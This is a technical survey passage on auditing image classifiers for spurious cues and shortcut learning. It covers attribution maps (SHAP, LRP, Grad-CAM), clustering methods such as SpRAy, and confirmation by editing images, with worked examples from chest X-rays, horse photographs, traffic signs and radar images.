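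Because results vary so much between cues, methods and settings, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the method before an audit. Developers first train networks that are guaranteed to use a known cue, then check whether their planned method finds it. For a SHAP audit of chest X-rays, this test should use the same explainer, fill and number of model calls as the audit. It should include both a thin line and a compact tag, since SHAP found one much more easily than the other. It should also include a network with a spurious score near zero for the same tag, because a tag highlighted on both networks' maps is little evidence of which one uses it.

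## Reading a map against the outline of the object

Unlike an experimenter who has planted a cue, someone auditing an ordinary classifier doesn't know where the map should show high credit, so auditors often compare the map with the outline of the object instead. They divide the total credit inside the outline by the total for the whole image, and treat a low score as a sign that the classifier has learned a spurious background.

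*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which proposes a way to train classifiers to ignore backgrounds, states the assumptions that would justify reading a map against the object's outline. Let m be a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The foreground is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by m, and the background is the image multiplied by 1 − m. The paper assumes that the foreground determines the class, that the background determines some other attribute, such as the type of landscape, and that any correlation between background and class is spurious.

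If all of this holds, the object's outline separates good evidence from bad. It doesn't hold when the background is legitimate evidence, or when a spurious cue lies on the object or has no particular location.

The score for a given classifier and map also depends on how we treat negative credit. In the earlier example of two patches under one light, the object's share was 3 and the background's was −2. The object gets 100% of the credit if we count only positive values, and 60% if we use absolute values.

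### Traffic signs in typical and random surroundings

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), Sielemann, Barner and colleagues tested the practice on computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. In half of their datasets, each sign stood where German traffic rules make it most likely, so wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children appeared in town. In the other half, the surroundings were random. They trained three networks on each dataset and measured the fraction of positive KernelSHAP credit that fell on the sign, using 16,400 test images with typical surroundings. The table gives the results for networks trained on signs seen from the front. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50.

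| Network | Trained with typical surroundings | Trained with random surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.619 | 0.637 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.742 |

Training with typical surroundings moved credit off the sign, here and in five of the six comparisons with varied camera angles. But the largest shift was 0.026, and the choice of network affected the score more. ResNet-50 trained with typical surroundings scored higher than either ConvNeXt trained with random surroundings, so an auditor who compared the scores would suspect the wrong network. Grad-CAM gave larger shifts, up to 0.128, but two of its nine comparisons went in the opposite direction.

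The score also depended on the task. When Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs alone, its score on those signs rose from 0.583 to 0.657. They suggest that a network that has to tell triangles from circles needs the background to see the edge of the sign, which is a legitimate reason to use it. But the networks trained on one shape also had only 25 signs to distinguish, so shape may not be the whole explanation.

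Some of the credit outside the signs comes from the method. KernelSHAP scored 32-by-32-pixel squares, so a square on the edge of a sign spreads its credit over both sides of the outline. Triangles also cover less area than rectangles of the same width and height, so they would score lower even on a map with uniform credit. Smaller squares didn't remove the difference between shapes.

When ConvNeXt-Small was trained on signs in typical surroundings, about 37% of its positive credit fell outside the sign, yet its accuracy hardly depended on the surroundings. It classified 99.89% of signs correctly in typical surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The version trained with random surroundings scored 99.88% in typical surroundings and 99.83% in random ones. Across all the networks, training with typical surroundings gave a small but consistent advantage on test images with typical surroundings.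 Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background credit isn't a fault in itself and that people should investigate its cause. The experiment supports this, but with accuracies so close to 100%, it can't show how much damage a stronger reliance on the background would do.

Backgrounds in ordinary photographs can be much more informative. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained networks on photographs from nine broad classes with the objects removed. The networks classified about 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. This shows that backgrounds correlate with the class, since the networks had nothing else to learn from. It doesn't show how much a network trained on complete photographs relies on the background, or whether relying on it would be a mistake. A lake is reasonable evidence for a boat if the classifier will sort holiday photographs, but poor evidence if it has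 to find boats on trailers.

### Cues on the object and cues without an outline

A network can also score highly while relying on a feature that only correlates with the class. Delzer and Bender describe a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and every other digit is white. A network can recognise a red zero by its colour, but the colour and the shape are in the same pen strokes. A network that used only the colour would therefore get a full score against an outline of the digit.

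A map can also highlight the object while something else affects the prediction. In *Lost in Context* (2024), the map for a picture of a sofa highlights the sofa, although the surroundings pushed the network's prediction towards "lakeside" and "coast". The Grad-CAM map in the experiment with sheep and red squares had the same fault.

Other cues, such as sharpness and contrast, have no outline. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of cue. If a network can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, its cue is associated with the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A classifier that relied on sharpness could still have a map centred on the lungs, because the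 lungs contain many edges that can be sharp or blurred. The test shows that a cue is available in the data, but whether a particular classifier uses it has to be checked separately.

Judging maps by how well they match the object's outline can penalise the most useful ones. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that when a network has learned a shortcut, a user may reject an accurate map because it highlights something unexpected.

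### The tag in the horse photographs

In the best-known discovery of a spurious cue from attribution maps, the cue did lie outside the object. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Both were highly accurate on horses.

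The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not SHAP. LRP passes credit for the output back through the layers, dividing it according to how much each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output itself. LRP doesn't hide any pixels, so it needs no fill to replace them.

The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Hardly any other class had such tags, and nobody had noticed this even though the dataset was widely used.

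Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the maps to choose where to edit, but the effects of the edits are the evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

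An auditor could easily have missed the tag. If a fifth of horse photographs have one, five photographs chosen at random will all lack it about a third of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class, and usually shrink it to reduce noise.
2. Measure how similar each map is to its nearest neighbours, and treat the maps as points joined by links whose strength is that similarity.
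3. Calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links. If the maps fell into four unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Weak links between the groups give four small eigenvalues followed by a jump.
4. Group the maps using the corresponding eigenvectors, and have a person inspect examples from each group.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the analysis produced four groups of horse photographs. The classifier detected a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, it detected the source tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. An outline score would not have distinguished the hurdles from the tags, since both lie outside the horse.

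SpRAy also found a cue that people had overlooked when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### When exceptions are rare

The groups can also help repair a classifier. Many repair methods need labels showing which images contain the cue, so they can give more weight to the exceptions, such as horses without tags. Delzer and Bender tested such methods with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy, using small datasets in which the cue almost always accompanied the class, as often happens in medicine.

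SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare, since a handful of unusual maps may not form a visible group. Rare exceptions also made it hard to choose between repaired classifiers, because the images set aside for that purpose contained too few of them. The most consistently effective method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need these labels. It generates altered images that change the classifier's decision and adds them to the training data.

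Clustering can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as the colour and shape of a digit, if it uses maps from deeper layers of the network, where different units tend to respond to different concepts. Those maps are hard for people to read directly, so the auditor has to work out what a cluster means from its example images.

### COVID-19 detectors and the outline of the lungs

For the COVID-19 detectors that learned positive and negative cases from different sources, the natural outline is that of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that the areas their maps highlighted outside the lungs included the left and right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the source of positive X-rays. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

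The maps frequently highlighted the shoulders, a less obvious cue. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. The maps alone couldn't have revealed that the model was apparently responding to how the patient was positioned, which differed between the sources.

They also trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive ones into convincing negatives. The model changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors nearly always classified the transformed images as the new class, which shows that the changes together included most of what the detectors used. This test can't separate the effects of the lungs, markers and borders, so the separate edits to markers and shoulders are better evidence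 about those cues.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the detectors losing half their performance at other hospitals. Simpler classifiers generalised no better, so excessive complexity was not the cause. It also didn't help to count patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in their X-rays. They also trained detectors on positive and negative cases from the same region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, but these detectors also performed well on similar images and poorly elsewhere.

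They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is plausible, since cues that transfer could account for some of the half that remained, but they didn't measure how much those cues contributed.

### Asking people what belongs to the object

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) replaces the single outline with labels for individual features. For selected units near the output of a trained network, it finds the photographs that activate each unit most strongly. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, see these photographs with the responsible area highlighted and judge whether that area is part of the main object. If it is, the feature is labeled "core" for the class, and otherwise "spurious". The unit's activations then mark the same feature in many other photographs without further human work.

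This lets auditors name specific backgrounds and accompanying objects. But "spurious" here means separate from the object, whether or not the association would hold elsewhere. Goggles on a skier and a copyright tag on a horse photo could both be labelled spurious, and a misleading colour on the object itself would count as core.

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) tested more directly what networks rely on by adding noise to either the object or the background. On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object, but there were exceptions in which background noise hurt a highly accurate network more. The study also sorted images by how well their attribution maps matched the object, and found spurious backgrounds among the poor matches. This is a sensible use of the outline, because a poor match only marks an image for closer inspection.

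### Removing one patch at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compares how much a network relies on the regions inside and outside an object's bounding box. It deletes each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and records how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The score is the largest fall outside the box divided by the largest fall inside it, so a score above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the box.

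Deleting a token doesn't require replacement pixels, but like any test of one region at a time, it misses cues that are duplicated elsewhere in the image.

The experiment compared three vision transformers with the same architecture. One was trained on labelled images. The other two were first trained without labels, DINO by training one network to match another and MAE by filling in missing parts of pictures. On the 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average scores were 0.64 for the first network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Training can therefore change how much a network relies on the surroundings even when the architecture and the answers are the same. Some of the highest scores came from real shortcuts, including watermarks.

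The boxes also have problems. The labelled network's highest class averages were 4.99 for space bars, 3.84 for pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and ImageNet has a separate class for typewriter keyboards with almost identical pictures. For rapeseed, some boxes enclose a few plants and others the whole field. The paper therefore calls its score a proxy for reliance on spurious features.

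Small objects are at a further disadvantage because most tokens lie outside their boxes. If a box contains 20 tokens and 176 lie outside it, the token with the largest effect would fall outside the box about 90% of the time even if the effects were random. Average scores are less affected by this, but they can hide a small watermark.

### Comparing three networks on medical scans

OSCAR, the three-network comparison from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, doesn't need an outline. To find what the tested network has in common with the one that predicts the sensitive attribute, beyond what both share with the balanced network, it takes these steps:

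1. Predict each region's rank in the tested network from its rank in the balanced network, and keep the error.
2. Do the same for the network that predicts the attribute.
3. Correlate the two sets of errors.

A high correlation means that where the tested network departs from the balanced one, it resembles the network that predicts the attribute.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the tested network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from images of 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. The correlation was about 0.9 for ResNet-50 and just under 0.8 for a second network. It was 0.89 for brain scans in which nearly all the Alzheimer's patients were men and nearly all the healthy people were women. As the researchers added more women without fluid and men with it to the X-ray training data, the correlation fell towards zero, as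 it should if it tracks the shortcut.

A network can contain information about sex without using it for the diagnosis. A simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the internal features of the X-ray ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.924 when the network was trained on heavily skewed data and 0.909 when it was trained on balanced data. The balanced network nevertheless treated the groups much more evenly. OSCAR's correlation distinguished the two networks far better than this test did.

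The maps came from Grad-CAM, so these results don't establish how well OSCAR would work with SHAP. The researchers checked the highlighted regions by weakening them inside the network and strengthening the regions linked to the task. In an experiment with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the map was moved to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%. For the chest X-rays, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with the other network. The researchers suspect that signs of sex, such as the shadow of breast tissue, are spread across the X-ray. They also note that fluid can appear in different places. In either case, one map for the whole dataset is too imprecise.

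### Several shortcuts in one collection

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAR by making the comparison separately for each image. Each image gets a shortcut map, which shows where the tested network resembles the attribute network, and a task map, which shows where it resembles the balanced network. The method then looks for eight recurring patterns and describes each image as a mixture of them.

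The patterns can help an auditor find likely mistakes. In one group of face photographs, the ten most typical images were 90% male and 80% blond, and the network misclassified nine of them. Achara and colleagues estimated each pattern's error rate from half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk of error. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors.

To check whether the maps located the right evidence, the researchers covered 32 of the 256 squares in each image. The table shows the change in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows how covering the shortcut squares changed the accuracy gap between the groups it classified best and worst.

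| Images | Shortcut squares covered | Task squares covered | Random squares covered | Gap with shortcut squares covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 | 1.2 wider |
| Chest X-rays | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 5.9 narrower |
| Birds on land or water | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 | 1.7 wider |
| Lymph-node tissue | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 | 9.7 wider |
| Moles | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 | 2.2 wider |

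The task maps clearly marked important regions in the first three collections, but the evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. If those maps had isolated the cue, covering it should have helped the group that the cue misleads and narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed only for the X-rays. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that covering squares may itself have disturbed the network.

In the tissue and mole images, random squares mattered about as much as task squares, or more. The spurious attribute in these collections was the hospital or archive an image came from, which can affect the staining, colour, resolution and texture of the whole image. Because such a cue is spread across the image, covering some of the squares can't remove it.

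The shortcut maps are also ambiguous. A region's score is the product of its two ranking errors, so it is positive when both networks rank the region higher than expected and also when both rank it lower. A bright square may therefore mark a region that both networks use little. For this reason, Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as measures of importance.

Changing the network's internal features worked better than covering pixels. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the average gap by between 0.1 and 12.8 points for both network types in all five collections. In the tissue and mole collections, weakening the shortcut regions alone didn't reliably narrow the gap, so the improvement there may have come mostly from strengthening the task regions.

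## Confirming reliance by changing the images

If a SHAP map highlights the hospital tag, an auditor has good reason to suspect that the classifier uses it. But the tag's SHAP values could also have come from the fill that replaces hidden pixels, or from coalitions that hide nearly the whole image. The auditor can test the suspicion by changing only the tag's pixels. If the output changes more than it would for another change of the same size in the same place, the classifier relies on the tag.

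### The procedure

1. **Choose images with and without the cue.** Take them from every class and from outside the training set.
2. **Compute SHAP maps for the class that the cue seems to favour.** Use marginal SHAP, try a second fill, and note the share of the cue's region.
3. **Add and remove the cue.** Paste it onto the images that lack it. In the others, replace it with whatever usually appears in that place. Record the raw score as well as the predicted class.
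4. **Repeat the change with a neutral patch.** It should match the cue in size, position and brightness but not in content. A tag with scrambled letters would do.
5. **Measure the association.** Using only the labels, compare how common the class is among images with and without the cue.
6. **Train a comparison model without the cue.** Cover the cue in every training image, then repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new model.

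The neutral patch shows how much of the effect comes from the pasting itself. The comparison model shows whether the classifier learned its response from the cue in its training images or would respond to any bright rectangle.

The change has to be made in the image, before the classifier processes it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that classifiers keep using a visual cue after it is removed partway through the computation, and warns that a map may still highlight a location that no longer controls the prediction.

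### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A SHAP map of a pneumonia detector highlights the hospital tag, so an auditor takes 1,000 untagged X-rays that the detector does not classify as pneumonia. When the auditor pastes the tag onto them, the detector classifies 870 as pneumonia, a spurious score of 0.87. With a neutral patch of the same size, it classifies 30 as pneumonia. At least 840 X-rays therefore change class with the tag but not with the patch, so the detector responds to what is on the tag, not just to the corner being covered.

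The auditor then covers the tag on 500 X-rays that the detector had classified as pneumonia, and the classification changes for only 200 of them. This is consistent with the first result because many of these patients do have pneumonia, and their clouded lungs keep the score high without the tag.

In the training data, 1,200 of 2,000 tagged X-rays (60%) show pneumonia, compared with 400 of 8,000 untagged ones (5%), so the tag is strongly associated with the label. Finally, the auditor retrains the detector with the tag covered in every image. The tag now changes the prediction for 40 X-rays and the patch for 35, so the original detector almost certainly learned its response to the tag from the tagged training images.

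If the neutral patch had moved 800 X-rays in the first test, the 870 would have meant little.

### From the results to a diagnosis

The table combines the three measurements. "Effect" means an effect clearly larger than that of the neutral patch.

| SHAP share | Effect of changing the region | Association with the label | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | Used and associated: a spurious cue or a real sign of the class |
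| High | Yes | No | Used but not associated: probably a suppressor |
| High | No | Yes | Associated but not used, unless the image contains a redundant cue |
| High | No | No | Neither used nor associated: the fill probably produced the share |
| Low | Yes | Yes | A missed cue |
| Low | Yes | No | A missed suppressor |
| Low | No | Yes | Associated but not used |
| Low | No | No | Neither used nor associated |

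When a region has a high share but no effect, the auditor should cover it together with the other highlighted regions before concluding that the classifier ignores it. When a region has an effect but a low share, the map understates the region's influence. This can happen when the fill matches the cue's colour or when the regions are too coarse to isolate the cue.

The clouded lung and the tag both belong in the first row. Only medical knowledge, or X-rays from other hospitals, can separate them.

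### Swapped markers and random patches

DeGrave and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. They had found the markers through maps made with expected gradients, which SHAP's Gradient explainer also uses, with COVID-negative training images as the background.

In the pair they show, the negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. To judge these shifts, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

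p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is how many of them had a larger effect in the same direction. For the positive X-ray p was 0.001, so no random patch matched the marker. For the negative one it was 0.005, so four patches did better.

The control could have been stricter. Random patches come from anywhere in the X-ray, and most presumably lack the sharp white edges of a printed letter. A marker with scrambled strokes would have shown whether the detector responded to the style of the letter or to any bright lettering.

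### Photographs that contain only the cue

Pasting and covering both produce artificial images. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) avoided this by finding real photographs that contain a suspected cue but not the object. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class.

The researchers began with a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each ImageNet class, they identified the main ways the network's internal features varied among the training images. They then started from a plain grey image and altered it to strengthen one of these variations at a time. If the result showed a bird feeder but no bird, and the network classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was a good candidate for a spurious feature. One researcher checked ten candidates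 for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the choices, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

For their illustrated examples, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for pictures that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them with ordinary training, all classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Two of the pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still classified them as hummingbirds, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. A feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, so a network can learn to predict a class from a cue alone even when most of the class's training images lack that cue.

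The researchers then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They used the AUC to measure how well a network's score for the class separates these photographs from real test images of the class. A network that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1.

| Network | Trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
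| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes. Training on it penalizes a network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird, which may explain part of the improvement. The network is also trained on many more images, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

The experiment shows that these features can produce the wrong class in ordinary photographs, but not how often they do. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two of their four networks had already misclassified, so a typical picture of a feeder may be less misleading. The pictures also don't come in matched pairs, and a garden with a feeder may resemble the hummingbird photographs in other ways, such as having red flowers.

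### Radar images without the vehicle

Another approach is to remove everything except the suspected cue. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with radar images of vehicles. MSTAR, the standard collection of these images for more than 25 years, has ten types of military vehicle. The newer ATRNet-STAR has 40 civilian types in five scenes.

Shaya trained one ConvNeXt-Small on full images, another on images with a square over the vehicle set to zero, and a third on images with everything outside that square set to zero. Shaya tested each network on images treated the same way as its training images.

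| Collection | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and testing | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in testing | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | about 2.5% |

The position of the hole might have revealed which vehicle it was, so Shaya trained another network that was given only which pixels were hidden. It scored 5.2% on ATRNet-STAR's familiar scenes, which means the hole accounts for very little of the 63.3%.

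The background-only figures, like the earlier test on photographs with the objects removed, show that the background is associated with vehicle type, not that the network given the full image relies on it. Part of the association may come from ATRNet-STAR's official split, which is random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. A network could therefore recognise a patch of ground it saw in training.

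The new scenes provide better evidence of reliance. On those scenes, the network trained only on vehicles beat the one trained on full images by 8 percentage points. The full-image network was given the same vehicles, so the background must have made its answers worse. It may have relied on what it had learned about the old backgrounds, or the unfamiliar clutter may have interfered with its classification. Also, the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, but the square around it is 80 by 80, so about two-thirds of a "vehicle-only" picture is ground or shadow.

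Shaya also cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who erased the background from MSTAR images and tested a network trained on full images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, although Shaya's network scored 98.5% when trained on the vehicles alone. The vehicle is enough to identify the class, but a network trained on images with backgrounds may still depend on them. Some of the drop probably occurred because the erased images looked unlike the ones the network was trained on.

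For the same reason, Shaya goes slightly too far in concluding that SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. When trained only on backgrounds, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 4 to 6 points in both collections. This shows that it can extract more information from backgrounds, but the two networks did about equally well on full images, and the results on new scenes didn't show which one relies on the background more.

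### New backgrounds for the same object

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, changed backgrounds to test 18 versions of CLIP, a type of network that classifies a photograph by comparing it with written class names. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the object's size, viewpoint, position and orientation. The resulting collection, COVAR, has 396,000 pictures.

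For one widely used version, new backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy doesn't prove reliance on the background. To find the cause of each error, they grouped similar patches of the picture and blocked the network's attention to one group at a time. If the groups that mattered most for the wrong answer lay mainly in the background, they counted the error as caused by the background. The table shows why they don't trust accuracy alone. Both figures in each row are for OpenAI's CLIP with the ViT-B/16 network.

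| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Share of errors that were background-driven |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background and object size | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint and changing the size lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, but only the change in size made errors caused by the background more common. An auditor who saw only the accuracy figures could easily blame the background for both drops.

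However, the 15.6% probably understates how much the background matters. Suppose CLIP recognises a chimpanzee partly by the forest. In a kitchen it loses that cue and mistakes the animal for a siamang, another ape. Because its attention is on the face, the method counts the error as foreground-driven, even though the new background caused it. Comparing the matched pictures could show the background's effect without any map, provided that the editing model left the animal unchanged. Passing each photograph through the editor with its original type of background would be a suitable neutral edit.

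*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* changes the training images instead, so it is a good source of models for comparison. A small network finds the object, an inpainting model completes the background behind it, and the classifier trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. For Waterbirds, a collection of bird images with artificial backgrounds, the object finder needed only 287 roughly labelled pictures.

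In the hardest version of that test, every landbird in the training set was on land and every waterbird was on water. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 68.4% of the test images correctly, and 33.4% in its worst combination of bird and background. Training with swapped backgrounds raised these figures to 95.1% and 92.2%. The birds alone were clearly enough to learn from, so the ordinary network's failures are strong evidence that it relied on the background. The method also resizes, moves and rotates the birds, which may account for some of the gain.

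Ordinary training and swapping sometimes score about the same. On the easiest set of computer-generated dog pictures, where a tenth of each breed's training images had a background shared by all breeds, ordinary training scored 89.1% in the worst group and swapping scored 88.9%.

### Overinterpretation

All these tests depend on a person recognising the cue. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that networks can make confident predictions from patterns in which people see nothing. The researchers call this overinterpretation.

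They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they repeatedly hid the pixel they could remove with the least drop in the network's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels remained, or about 51 of 1,024. The table gives the accuracy of one of their networks, ResNet20, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

| Images in training | Images in testing | Accuracy |
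|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people who saw the selected pixels from 100 pictures named the right class 19.2% of the time.

ImageNet gave similar results. A network needed an average of about 9% of a photograph to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels it needed were often near the border. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. A network trained on a selected 10% of the pixels scored 71.4% on test images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77.5% for the network trained on full photographs.

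Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the collection, not just a quirk of overconfident networks. The retraining supports this, but the pixels were selected to preserve the first network's answer, so their positions may reveal that answer to the second network, whatever their colours are. A network given only the positions, like Shaya's control for the hole, would measure this leak. The positions of the random pixels can't leak the answer, and a network still reached 50.3% with those pixels, so a good deal of class information survives in 5% of a picture.

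We can be less certain that a network uses its selected pixels when the whole picture is visible. The search picks one set from an enormous number of possibilities and scores each set on an almost entirely blank picture. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's selected pixels to another ResNet18 that differed only in its starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. A test of reliance would alter the 51 selected pixels in the full image and compare the effect with that of altering 51 others.

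Overinterpretation also makes it harder to distinguish the pixels a model uses from those that "only correlate" with the class. A classifier learns to use pixels because they correlate with the label, alone or in combination. The edge of a plate correlates with pizza, so the network may use it as well as the cheese. That leaves the two earlier questions of whether changing the pixels affects the output and whether their association with the label holds in other data.

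Carter and colleagues point out that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful map of it should look meaningless too. An auditor who prefers methods with tidy maps may therefore be choosing the less accurate ones.

### Edits that change more than the cue

Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is easy, but adding a disease or removing a pacemaker without disturbing the rest of the image is much harder. Researchers increasingly use generative models for such edits. The edited pictures are called counterfactual images because they show how the original would have looked if one thing had been different. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add or remove a suspected shortcut while changing only a limited part of the image.

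Delzer and Bender say that an edit should ideally change only one concept. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult that is. Their editor adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray from a written request, and radiologists judged about 93% of the results realistic. When the researchers gave edited X-rays to four existing classifiers, adding one disease also changed the predictions for the other diseases. In Ark+, the classifier least affected, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every tested finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

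The radiologists also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays to which the editor was supposed to add only fluid in the lungs, compared with 35% to 50% for the other diseases. The editor had been trained on real X-rays, in which these conditions often occur together, so it reproduced the correlation that the test was supposed to break. A classifier that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be right, which makes the test weaker evidence for Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another.

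This can't easily explain every result, such as a higher score for hernia after the editor added lung fluid. The researchers acknowledge that the editor may also leave changes that people can't see, and networks can respond strongly to those. Each patient's set consisted of the original X-ray and six versions with an added disease. A seventh version, passed through the editor without adding a disease, would have served as the neutral patch.

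### Cues that nobody suspects

An auditor can test only the changes someone thinks of. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, widen the search by automating it. One network divides each image into named segments, such as "rock" or "person". The software then edits the segments one at a time and counts how often edits to segments with each name change the predicted class. For a network trained on images of climbers only on natural rock, edits to "rock" segments made up 46.2% of the edits that changed a prediction of "climbing".

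The measured effect of a rare cue depends on which images are counted. Hinns and Martens planted a watermark on 10% of the horse pictures in a collection of horses and zebras. Removing it changed the answer in only 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for trees. But when they counted only the images in which the software had detected a watermark, removing it changed the answer in 24.5%, the highest rate for any segment. The rate was 23.8% for banners, the next highest, and 21.7% for rocks. Without a neutral edit for comparison, these figures are too close together to single out the watermark.

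The choice of edit also affects the results. Blurring calm water hardly changes it, so Hinns and Martens replaced the water around rowing boats with generated grass. In one picture, the generator also altered the faces of the people in the boat and put text on the grass.

The search is limited to things the software has labels for. The standard segmentation network has 133 labels, and "watermark" isn't one of them, so the researchers had to use a second network to detect watermarks. Neuhaus and colleagues didn't have to name the bird feeder in advance, but a person still had to recognise it in the generated picture. Both methods would probably miss a cue made of 51 scattered pixels.
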